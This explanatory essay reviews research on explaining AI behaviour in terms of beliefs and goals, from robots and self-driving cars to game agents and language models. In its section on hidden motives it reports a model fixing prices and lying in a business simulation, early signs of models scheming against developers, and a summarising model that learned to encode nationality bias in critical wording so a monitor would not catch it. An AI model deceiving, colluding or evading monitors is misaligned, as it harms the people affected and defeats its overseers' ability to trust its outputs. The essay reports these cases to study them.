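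However, the researchers were generous in deciding which explanations referred to a robot's mind. They included "The fridge was empty" because it implies that the robot had perceived the fridge, yet an account of the robot's sensors and program could begin with the same fact. They counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire, though it might refer to the purpose of the chore. The study is better evidence that people explain a robot's actions by its surroundings and purposes than that they imagine a mind behind every action.

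### How people explain a self-driving car

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how people explain the behaviour of self-driving cars. It used 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In the first part, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of the animations and learned where a blue car was going. The text called it a "self-driving car" for half of the participants and just a "car" for the other half.

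After each animation, participants described what the car did, explained why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, explained how the scene had influenced it, and described changes to the scene that would make it act differently. In the second part, 382 other people rated 986 of the responses, excluding the plain descriptions. Each rater saw one animation and 13 explanations of it.

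People referred to purpose even when nobody had asked them to. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38 percent) contained wording the researchers classed as purposive, such as "in order to" or a remark that the car waited for pedestrians to cross. Raters also preferred explanations that referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The extent to which an explanation seemed to refer to these was the best predictor of its rated quality and of whether people thought it helped them judge when to trust the car. In one scene, a car turned a corner and stopped at a crossing. An explanation that it acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

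The advantage of explanations that cite a purpose is less clear when responses are compared by the request they answered. Responses about why the car acted and responses about what influenced it were both rated higher than descriptions of a changed scene, by almost the same margin (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The descriptions of a changed scene were also at a disadvantage, because raters judged them as explanations of why the car acted, which their writers had not been asked to give.

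Telling the people who wrote the explanations that the car was self-driving made no detectable difference to how much purpose their explanations expressed or how good raters found them. Every rater was told the car was self-driving when asked about quality and trust, so the study did not test whether raters would accept talk of goals more readily for a human driver.

The study also did not test whether any explanation was true. Participants explained movements in an animation, not the decisions of a particular AI model, and Gyevnar and colleagues left open whether explanations that cite a purpose help people predict what a car will do. Of the 54 participants who wrote explanations, 48 had a driving licence. Their driving experience is a good guide to what a human driver would be thinking, but the study gives no evidence of how well it applies to a car's software.

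### A machine that supplies the human reasons

A computer can take the observer's place in guessing why a system acted as it did. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced AI rationalization, which means explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They tried it on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a road full of cars and then a river on floating logs.

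The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played the game. The players matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of moves and explanations. From these, the researchers wrote rules that could generate similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a neural network of a kind used for translating between languages. It took the layout of the game before a move, the move itself and the layout afterwards, and produced an English sentence. Finally, they attached this network to a game-playing agent, so that the agent's actions came with reasons in the style of a human player.

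Such an agent can work quite unlike a human player. One standard method, which the same group used for Frogger in later work, stores an estimate of future reward for every move in every situation. The agent makes the move with the highest estimate. A literal explanation of a step to the right would be that "right" had the highest estimate. The later translator's explanation of such a step was that cars were to the left and in front, so the frog needed to move right to avoid them.

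On three versions of the game, the translator produced the appropriate kind of sentence 69 to 80 percent of the time. Always giving the most common kind would have scored about 17 to 20 percent. A sentence counted as appropriate if it matched the rules based on the players' remarks. A translator with a perfect score would therefore have reproduced what a human player would say, and the test did not check whether this matched the agent's reasons.

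Ehsan and colleagues then asked 53 people to compare three robots that behaved identically. One gave humanlike reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave reasons was ranked first most often. One participant said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another felt able to get into its mind. Neither of the other robots gave reasons in words, so the result doesn't show that people prefer humanlike reasons to accurate ones that are equally easy to read.

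In a larger follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected over 2,000 explanations from 60 players and trained a translator on them directly. The game paused after every move so the player could explain it aloud. In a study with 128 raters, the generated sentences did better than sentences picked at random from the players' remarks, but worse than the best human ones. Some raters judged them by asking, in one participant's words, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" That is a good test of whether a sentence sounds human. Here it was also a fair test of the reason, because human players, not an AI, had made the moves that the raters saw.

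The follow-up also compared two versions of the translator, one that received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. Another 65 people compared their sentences. Of these, 48 said the whole-board sentences made them more confident in the agent's ability, and 15 said this of the other sentences. The 48 thought the whole-board sentences showed planning and foresight. The researchers had found, however, that their agent learned to play well when it could see only a limited area. If the whole-board translator were used to explain that agent's moves, its sentences could mention a log that the agent had no information about.

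A more accurate translator would not solve this problem. The translator's input describes the game and the move, but not how the agent chose the move. If a program that moves at random happened to make the same move in the same position, the translator would produce the same sentence about avoiding cars. The sentence therefore can't be evidence for one account of the agent's choice over another.

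Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that the explanations their system generated need not reflect the agent's true decision process, and that people who need a deeper account may also need other methods. In the follow-up they dropped the word "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses. Language models now also produce fluent reasons for their own answers, but a human-sounding reason is no better evidence of the true decision process in their case.

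A generated sentence may still happen to be true, and someone with access to the game could test it. If the agent moved right because of the cars, removing them should change its move, at least in some positions. The test would have to be run on the agent, because more opinions about the sentence would not show whether it is true.

### Researchers and their heat maps

People who build game-playing agents also attribute human thoughts to them. They often start from a saliency map, a picture of the screen in which bright areas mark what affected the agent's output most. To make one common type, a program blurs a small part of the image, measures how much the agent's output changes, and repeats this across the screen. The map resembles a record of where a person was looking, so it is easy to go on to say what that person must have been thinking.

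In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

Some of the claims attribute human thoughts or feelings to the agent. In a racing game, the bright area moved from the cars to the counter showing how many were left to overtake, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In a submarine game, others wrote that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues objected that it is unclear what observation could disprove such a claim. The agent shot the diver, but it might shoot at everything that moves.

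The three claims with further evidence were much less favourable to the agents. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet beside the usual path, and the agent did not collect it. In Space Invaders, an agent always attacked from the left. When the researchers turned the enemy formation round, it still attacked from the left and failed. Another group suspected that a submarine agent had not learned to surface for air, and in further games it died mostly of suffocation.

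### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, including a famous one about Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys the bricks at the top. Trained agents do make tunnels, and the saliency map can be bright around an unfinished one. A human player would be aiming at the tunnel, so it is natural to say that the agent is too.

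To make this testable, the researchers specified what was bright on the map (the bricks), what the agent had supposedly learned (to recognise a partly finished tunnel), and what behaviour should result (moving the paddle to hit the ball there). If that was right, the tunnel should stay about as bright wherever it was, because an agent that recognises tunnels should recognise one in any position.

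They used a version of the game in which they could rearrange the objects. This is a better test than blurring the picture, because the agent would never see a blurred patch in play. The tunnel became less bright when they shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so to check whether only tunnels near the paddle mattered, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern still did not return. The brightness depended on where things were on the screen, not just on whether there was a tunnel or how far it was from the paddle.

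This counts against the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, though it might still aim at them in some places. The researchers measured the brightness of the map, but counting how often the ball entered the moved tunnel would have tested the aiming more directly.

Their other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. On the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way around. The researchers held the displayed number fixed, made it count down from 3,000, repeatedly reset it to zero, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, so the display did influence its play. But the map stayed nearly the same whether the damage was large or small, so it could not be used to tell how much the score mattered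 or what the agent used it for.

They had also noticed that enemies seemed brighter when close to the player. A human player worries most about the nearest enemy, so the agent seemed to have learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not confirm the pattern. The correlation had the opposite sign for two of the five enemies, and moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness. A second type of map did show nearby enemies as somewhat brighter in ordinary play, but moving the enemies again had little effect.

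Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them.

### Guessing an agent's goal when the answer is known

In most of these cases nobody knew the right explanation beforehand. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly. 100 people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and tried to pick the right goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

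People scored 53.0 percent when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. They scored 34.9 percent with a forecast of its future rewards, 28.7 percent with a description of its next move, and 22.5 percent with a saliency map. With the maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often thought that the agent trained to die was trying to eat dots.

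Towers and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the next move preferred to believe in sensible goals. Across 400 answers, people chose survival 144 times, dots 111 times and dying 86 times, which fits the idea that they fill in goals from what a human player would want. However, they chose pills and ghosts, also a sensible goal, only 59 times, so a preference for sensible goals can't be the whole explanation.

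People's accuracy did not correlate with how well they thought they understood a type of explanation or how easy they found it to use. When given descriptions of the next move, they were less accurate the more confident they felt.

### Persuading people with empty explanations

If people can't tell a good explanation from a bad one by how it feels, someone could exploit this. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) imagined a shop owner paying for recommendations that would send drivers past the shop. They tested this risk with maps that showed several routes and their travel times. Each of 50 participants first chose a route alone. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, with an explanation that gave no genuine reason for taking it. The participant then chose again.

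The explanations were based on published findings about what people like. One agent gave a long and entirely true explanation of topics such as directness and traffic signals but added nothing new about the route. Another compared its route only with slower ones. A third discussed general formulas for distance and speed, and a fourth flattered the participant's "discerning taste".

Of the 50 participants, 44 (88 percent) changed their route at least once, and the same number chose to have one of the agents installed in their car. The lecture and the selective comparison each changed the participant's choice a little over 43 percent of the time, the flattery 18 percent and the formulas 15 percent. The most humanlike agent was among the least persuasive, which suggests that an explanation can mislead people without encouraging them to imagine a mind.

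Some people might have changed their choice just from looking at the map again. The best available comparison is another agent that also recommended a poor route but ranked all the routes by speed in a plain table. It changed people's choices 10.7 percent of the time. The table made the faster routes easy to see, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing the empty explanation from the effect of adding useful information. Masters and colleagues recommend that systems help people make comparisons for themselves.

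### The case for explaining by goals

Gyevnar and colleagues point out, however, that a goal can remain a good explanation when the details change. If someone intends to drive home and the usual road is closed, she will take another. Someone who knows her goal can predict that she will still get home, but knowing only her usual turns would not be enough. If a system really does pursue a goal this flexibly, naming the goal gives a short, familiar and useful explanation.

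Jacovi and colleagues defend a related standard, under which an explanation succeeds if it gives people a picture of the system that further observations don't contradict. Faithfulness helps but isn't strictly necessary, and we accept explanations from one another without any guarantee that they are correct. This standard is weak when the further observations aren't varied enough. The explanation "it wants the coin" fitted every training level of CoinRun, so it would have counted as successful until somebody moved the coin. Jacovi and colleagues accept that someone has to decide how much searching for contradictions is enough.

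Explanations by goals can also draw attention away from the people who designed a system. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could do this after an accident by describing its car as if the car had decided like a person.

Recent work tries to keep the familiar form of these explanations but take the goals from the system instead of from the observer's imagination. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that calculates them from recorded behaviour. Researchers first list desires that a self-driving car might have, such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. From recordings of real driving, they estimate how often the car takes each action *a* in each situation *s*, and how often that leads to a new situation *s′*:

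P(*s′*, *a* | *s*) = P(*a* | *s*) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The car's intention to fulfil a desire is the total probability of all paths from its present situation that end with the desired action in the desired place. If that probability is high for avoiding collisions, and braking helps the car avoid them, the method can explain that the car stopped because it intended to avoid a collision. It can also reveal that a car ignores stop signs.

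This is easier to check than a guess about what a driver would think, because the numbers could have come out differently. But a high probability can mean either that the car's choices favour an outcome or that the outcome is easy to reach, and Montese is working on a way to separate the two. The method also relies on the recordings to tell desires apart. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent almost always got the coin, so by this definition it had a strong intention to get it. Montese also doubts that such explanations would be reliable for agents that contain language models.

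In some systems, the goals are part of the program. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose actions by working through a tree of goals, conditions and preferences that a programmer has written. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes one that fetches coffee. When asked why it got its own staff card, the agent can give six reasons, including that it wanted coffee from the kitchen, that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office, which had better coffee, and that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

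Both answers use the language of beliefs and desires, as the Frogger sentences do, but here software draws them from the same tree that determines what the agent does. If the tree had contained a different preference, the agent could have acted differently, and the answer would have changed too.

Winikoff tested whether people benefit from such explanations, using 104 participants and descriptions of two systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones ("why this instead of that?"), and a third read none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with close to 3 for both. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation, for which the medians were 3.33 and 3.5. In two of the six scenarios, people who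 read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than those who read none.

When participants chose directly between the two kinds, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation disappoints people when it rules out an alternative they hadn't considered. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation included why the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but not that the pancake was ready to turn. He advises letting people name the alternative themselves.

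## Beliefs and goals as a predictive model

Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent has its preferences written into its program, so anyone who can read the program can check an explanation based on them. Few systems that make decisions about people work this way. A neural network that scores prisoners for parole consists of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can identify the part that holds its beliefs about burglary.

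The philosopher John Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an intentional explanation often doesn't need to describe a system's internals. In his view, people can use it to judge whether a decision was justified if it is brief and predicts what the system will do.

### Why brevity and prediction might be enough

Zerilli has in mind people who need to assess a decision, such as a prisoner appealing against a risk score. He compares them to residents whose council has banned tall buildings. It would help the residents to know that council members wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary for that, because they could argue with this reason. They could do nothing with scans of the members' brains taken at crucial moments before the vote, and a complete record of a neural network's calculations would be equally useless to the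 prisoner.

A short explanation can still be false, so Zerilli also requires it to predict. If the factors it cites were at work, we should be able to use them to predict the same outcome in a replay of events, and to predict decisions on new cases much better than chance. Prediction alone isn't enough either, because an exact copy of the network would predict every score without helping anyone understand the scores.

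In Zerilli's parole example, the network's beliefs include the facts entered about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. One such generalisation might be that prisoners over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 on a ten-point scale are high-risk. Others might concern good behaviour and the number of past offences. Anyone who knew these beliefs could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 will get a low risk score. Real systems can be this predictable, and Zerilli cites a risk tool used in several American states. It used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its scores from a person's age and number of previous convictions. If a network had learned to associate Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner could challenge the score in court because of that belief alone.

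The network's goal contributes much less. That goal is to assign risk scores, and Zerilli accepts that this comes close to saying that the network wants to do what it does. He also accepts that an explanation without beliefs or goals would serve just as well if it were equally brief and predictive. In one of his examples, researchers found that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. We can say that the classifier believed snow indicates a wolf, or that it labelled animals on snow as wolves. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, and either gives us enough to reject the classifier's reason. His argument therefore supports short, predictive rules, whether or not they mention beliefs.

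An explanation can also predict ordinary cases accurately while naming the wrong rule. Zerilli considers a risk model that uses criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race, but has no information about race itself. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, he writes, but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. An intervention would expose the error, because two prisoners of different races with the same age and criminal history would get identical scores. A prisoner who relied on the explanation might appeal on the ground that the model used race and lose, when a complaint about how it used criminal history might have succeeded.

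Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, most obviously when the brief one doesn't predict reliably. Engineers also need more detail to repair or improve a system. He suggests, more tentatively, that we should expect fuller explanations from systems so simple that they hardly make decisions at all. A deeper explanation may also be needed when a reason is clear but nobody can tell whether it is a good one. For example, a medical system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. Doctors who knew only that the system "believed" asthma patients to be at low risk might give them less of the treatment that was saving them.

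### The comparison with human officials

Zerilli argues that we already accept such explanations from people. A judge may explain a lenient sentence by saying that the offender seemed remorseful and that she wanted to rehabilitate him, and we don't ask how her brain produced the decision. Zerilli thinks a machine that takes over an official's job should by default meet the same standard, especially since brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks.

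He had made a similar case with others. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reviewed evidence that much human decision-making is itself opaque, and argued that some proposed rules for AI would set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if this is so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, as do Günther and Kasirzadeh in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, who argue that some situations call for a higher standard for algorithms.

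The second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true. Someone with access to a neural network can give it the same case a thousand times in minutes, changing one fact each time and clearing its memory in between. Nobody can test a judge or a parole board this way, and we may accept a judge's stated reasons partly because we have no better way to check them. That doesn't justify skipping a better check when one is available.

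The comparison also leaves the required accuracy vague. Zerilli asks that explanations of machine decisions predict at least as well as those human decision-makers give. But he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives, in which case a tester would not know what score to aim for.

### Can we assume that the system has nothing to hide?

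Zerilli thinks we can predict a machine's decisions from its beliefs more reliably than we can a person's. A parole officer might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release. Her beliefs about reoffending would then be a poor guide to her decisions until someone exposed her real motive. Machine learning systems, he writes, are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations", so once we know a system's beliefs we can safely assume that it acts on them.

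He was writing about supervised networks, which learn to reproduce the answers in a set of labelled examples. The assumption is still reasonable for a network that only turns 80 facts about a prisoner into a score, but it is much less safe for language models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business to maximise profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write that models show early signs of being able to scheme against their developers, though they doubt that many published examples of deception were strategic. To find out whether a deception was strategic, researchers have to change the situation and check whether the behaviour still serves the supposed motive.

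An explanation can also go wrong in this way when the system has no hidden motive. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. Smith and colleagues think this was probably a learned reflex, not a plan to fool the monitor. Either way, someone who read only the summaries could conclude that the model had doubts about the applicants' finances, and would not learn that nationality had affected the wording.

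### The problem of fitting any behaviour

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a hopeless business plan is excellent. It might want to be accurate and believe the plan is good, or it might want to please the user and believe the plan is bad. The reply fits both explanations. If a later reply counts against one of them, a defender can revise the proposed belief or goal to make the explanation fit again. With enough freedom to make such revisions, some set of beliefs and goals will fit anything a system does.

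This is less of a problem with animals. As Smith and colleagues point out, we can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. A dog that creeps towards unattended food presumably believes that nobody is watching. With language models, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and we can't determine both from a single action.

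The objection also affects Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and goals if assuming that it does helps us predict it. On this view, an ingenious enough observer could find agency anywhere. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that the view can make agency seem to be "in the eye of the beholder".

Smolin and Wilder (2026) put the objection mathematically in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, pointing out that a single number can encode any behaviour if we are free to choose how to read it. For example, we could record a system's answers to 16 yes-or-no questions as 1 for yes and 0 for no, write the digits after a decimal point, and call the result, say 0.0110100111010001, the system's "degree of belief". We could then say that its first answer depends on the first digit, its second answer on the second digit, and so on. This belief accounts for all 16 answers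 but predicts nothing, because knowing 15 of the digits doesn't help us work out the last one.

To avoid this, researchers have to limit in advance how beliefs and goals can lead to actions, then test whether the explanation still predicts the agent's behaviour. One method does this for goals by calculating from recorded behaviour how likely an agent is to achieve a goal the observer has stated. Smolin and Wilder do it for beliefs by telling a language model which goal to pursue and working out what it must believe.

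### Policy graphs: testing a stated goal

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, start with a cleaning robot that stops work and leaves. People will say that its battery was low and it went to recharge. The researchers consider such guesses useful but risky, since they may rest on a handful of observations. They want to quantify them.

An observer records the agent many times and sorts what happens into a limited set of states, such as "battery low, far from the dock", and actions, such as "dock". The observer then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and how often each state follows. The result is a policy graph, a network of states joined by actions and their probabilities. Building one requires no access to the agent's program.

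Next, the observer defines a desire as an action taken in a certain kind of state. For the robot, this could be docking when its battery is low and it is next to the dock. As in Montese's work on self-driving cars, the strength of the intention is the total probability of all paths that end with the agent taking that action in such a state. Finally, the observer chooses a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which they will say the agent has the intention.

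Suppose the robot's battery is low and it is on the far side of the room. In the recordings, it gets near its dock from there with probability 0.6, and once there it docks with probability 0.9. If it never gets a second chance, the value is

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

An observer with a threshold of 0.5 would say that the robot intends to recharge, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would not. The observer can also use these probabilities to explain a single action. If the robot turns round and reaches the dock, the probability of recharging rises from 0.54 to 0.9, so the observer can say that it turned round because this made recharging more likely. The method gives no reason for an action that has no chance of raising the probability of fulfilling any intention the observer has ascribed.

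Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose two measures of how well a set of desires explains an agent. The attributed intention probability is the share of time in which the observer can ascribe an intention to the agent. The expected intention is the average probability that an ascribed intention will be fulfilled. In the invented example below, the robot spends most of its time with a well-charged battery.

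| State of the robot | Share of time | Probability of docking on a low battery |
|---|---|---|
| Battery well charged | 70% | 0.20 |
| Battery low, far from the dock | 20% | 0.54 |
| Battery low, next to the dock | 10% | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the observer can ascribe the intention 30 percent of the time, and the robot will fulfil it with an average probability of (0.20 × 0.54 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.30, or 0.66. With a threshold of 0.7, the average probability rises to 0.90, but the observer can ascribe the intention only 10 percent of the time.

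This trade-off addresses the objection that any behaviour can be explained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that an observer could probably explain everything an agent does by using a low enough threshold and a long enough list of desires. But the agent would then fail to fulfil many of the intentions ascribed to it, so the second measure would be low.

They tried the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. They recorded 1,500 games of up to 400 steps for each graph. They registered desires to put the first onion in an empty pot, to add onions to a pot already in use, and to deliver soup, which was the only one of the three that had earned a reward in training.

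In a cramped kitchen, two agents that had trained together divided the work completely, with one cooking and the other delivering. An agent that moved at random very rarely fulfilled the desires. In another kitchen, where the cooks had to pass items over a counter, the observer could seldom ascribe any intention to an agent that had trained with a partner that imitated human players. The recordings showed that this was because the agent spent 80 percent of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions.

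In the cramped kitchen, when an agent stood in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hand, its calculated intention to serve the soup was 0.505, barely above the researchers' threshold of 0.5, although most people would be sure it was about to serve. Almost half the time, the agent did not go on to serve it. Its partner was near the dishes and often took one too, and could then get stuck holding it and stop cooking. The researchers concluded that the agent often left the serving to its partner.

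The 0.505 figure comes from counting, but the last explanation is another interpretation of the kind the method was meant to test. The researchers could check it by placing the partner far from the dishes. If the partner's position was the reason, the agent should serve more often.

The method also depends on which facts the observer records. It assumes that the agent's next action depends only on its present state. If a robot returns to its dock on a timer and the observer records its battery level but not the time, the graph will show a strong intention to recharge, because the robot's battery is always low when it docks. A policy graph can't predict what the robot would do in a situation that never occurred in the recordings, such as having its battery replaced halfway through a job.

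### Sixteen questions and one hidden number

Policy graphs test an agent's goals but not its beliefs. The only beliefs in them are the observer's own counts. Smolin and Wilder studied beliefs instead, asking whether a language model's answers to many different questions about the same case all reflect one degree of belief.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge one of the players. In the third, it read about a social science experiment, and the unknown fact was whether people in condition A had a higher average result than people in condition B.

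For each case, the researchers asked the model 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, with the answer given as a number, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between ranges. Another asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented the decision in three ways, each with four sets of stakes. In one version, the researchers told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. A matching version offered a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In the third, they told the model that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

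Anyone who follows the instructions and cares only about the average result should give these three the same answer. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is greater than 0.2. Fixing the goal in this way let the researchers treat differences between answers as evidence about beliefs.

Their statistical model gives each case one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which stands for the language model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no question *j*, the probability of a yes is given by

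logit P(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* greater than 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The values of α and β can differ between questions but not between patients, so only *z* distinguishes one patient from another. Because β is positive, a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. That rules out the trick with the digits, where a slightly higher number could turn any answer from yes to no. Suppose β is 2 and yes and no are equally likely when *z* is 0.2. The probability of a yes is then about 16 percent when *z* is 0.1, and 94 percent when *z* is 0.5. In the model, answers to the numerical question scatter around *z* itself.

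The researchers estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they worked out *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions rank two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

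For highly capable language models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with capability. The nine models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of question that had played no part in fitting the statistical model. For this, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for all three ways of presenting the decision, and took the threshold τ from the instructions:

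logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this to two of the presentations and predicted answers to the third. For example, they might use the probability thresholds and the costs of errors to predict which bets a model would accept. They did the same with domains, and finally changed the presentation and the domain together. For the most capable models, the rankings were still nearly perfect, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than on familiar kinds of question.

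The researchers also tried allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve linking *z* to the answers. Neither change made a noticeable difference to the predictions. The extra flexibility should have helped if the single number had succeeded only by forcing unrelated answers into one formula.

Another check compared the language model's decisions with the truth about each case. Suppose two patients have the same *z*, but the model recommends screening only one of them. If *z* captures everything the model inferred from their profiles, that patient should be no more likely than the other to have the disease. For capable models, decisions were only weakly related to the truth among cases with the same *z*.

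Weaker models' answers tended to rise and fall together, so they were not simply random. But these models often switched from no to yes at a different probability from the one in the instructions, and many were more reluctant when the decision took the form of a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model which gives a disease a probability of 30 percent and then refuses a favourable bet may still have a degree of belief, but not convert it consistently into numbers and choices. In the strongest model, these differences largely disappeared. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers.

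This is good evidence that a brief explanation in terms of belief can predict behaviour, as Zerilli requires, at least for single decisions about one yes-or-no fact. It is weaker evidence that the models have beliefs in any richer sense. A simple formula that calculated a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and compared it with the threshold in each question would pass the same tests. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models believe anything.

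The method could also miss consistent deception. If a model hid its real estimate and answered all 16 questions as if the patient were healthy, *z* would be low and would fit the answers very well. The score describes the belief the model acts on in the test, so it would not show whether the model behaved differently elsewhere.

### What holds the beliefs?

When an airline's chatbot "believes" that a flight is on time, the belief could belong to the trained network that serves thousands of customers at once, to one conversation, or to the helpful character the chatbot presents. These possibilities lead to different predictions about what the chatbot will tell the next customer.

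Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the network has no beliefs of its own. It continues text plausibly, and when the text is a dialogue with a knowledgeable assistant, it plays the assistant. We can describe the character as having beliefs and goals, as we would a character in improvised theatre, without ascribing them to the network that plays it.

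They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers yes or no to questions about it. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one. It can make each answer consistent with the previous ones while many objects remain possible. One can test this by having the chatbot reveal its object at the end, then regenerating that last reply. If it sometimes names a different object that also fits all its answers, it can't have chosen one at the start. Explaining its earlier answers by saying "it was thinking of a cat" would then be wrong, even if the chatbot did name a cat.

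Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot could avoid this by writing an object in a hidden note before the game began. Their argument concerns base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. Many later models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text can have a similar effect to the note.

Smolin and Wilder measured the size of this effect in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model reason about the case five separate times without settling on a number, then estimate the probability five separate times from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the estimate followed. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, but usually less well than answers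 that followed the same piece did. So copies of the same network tend to share beliefs, but each copy can also develop beliefs specific to its conversation. If a customer complains about a conversation with a chatbot, asking the chatbot again in a new conversation may not reveal what it believed in the original one.

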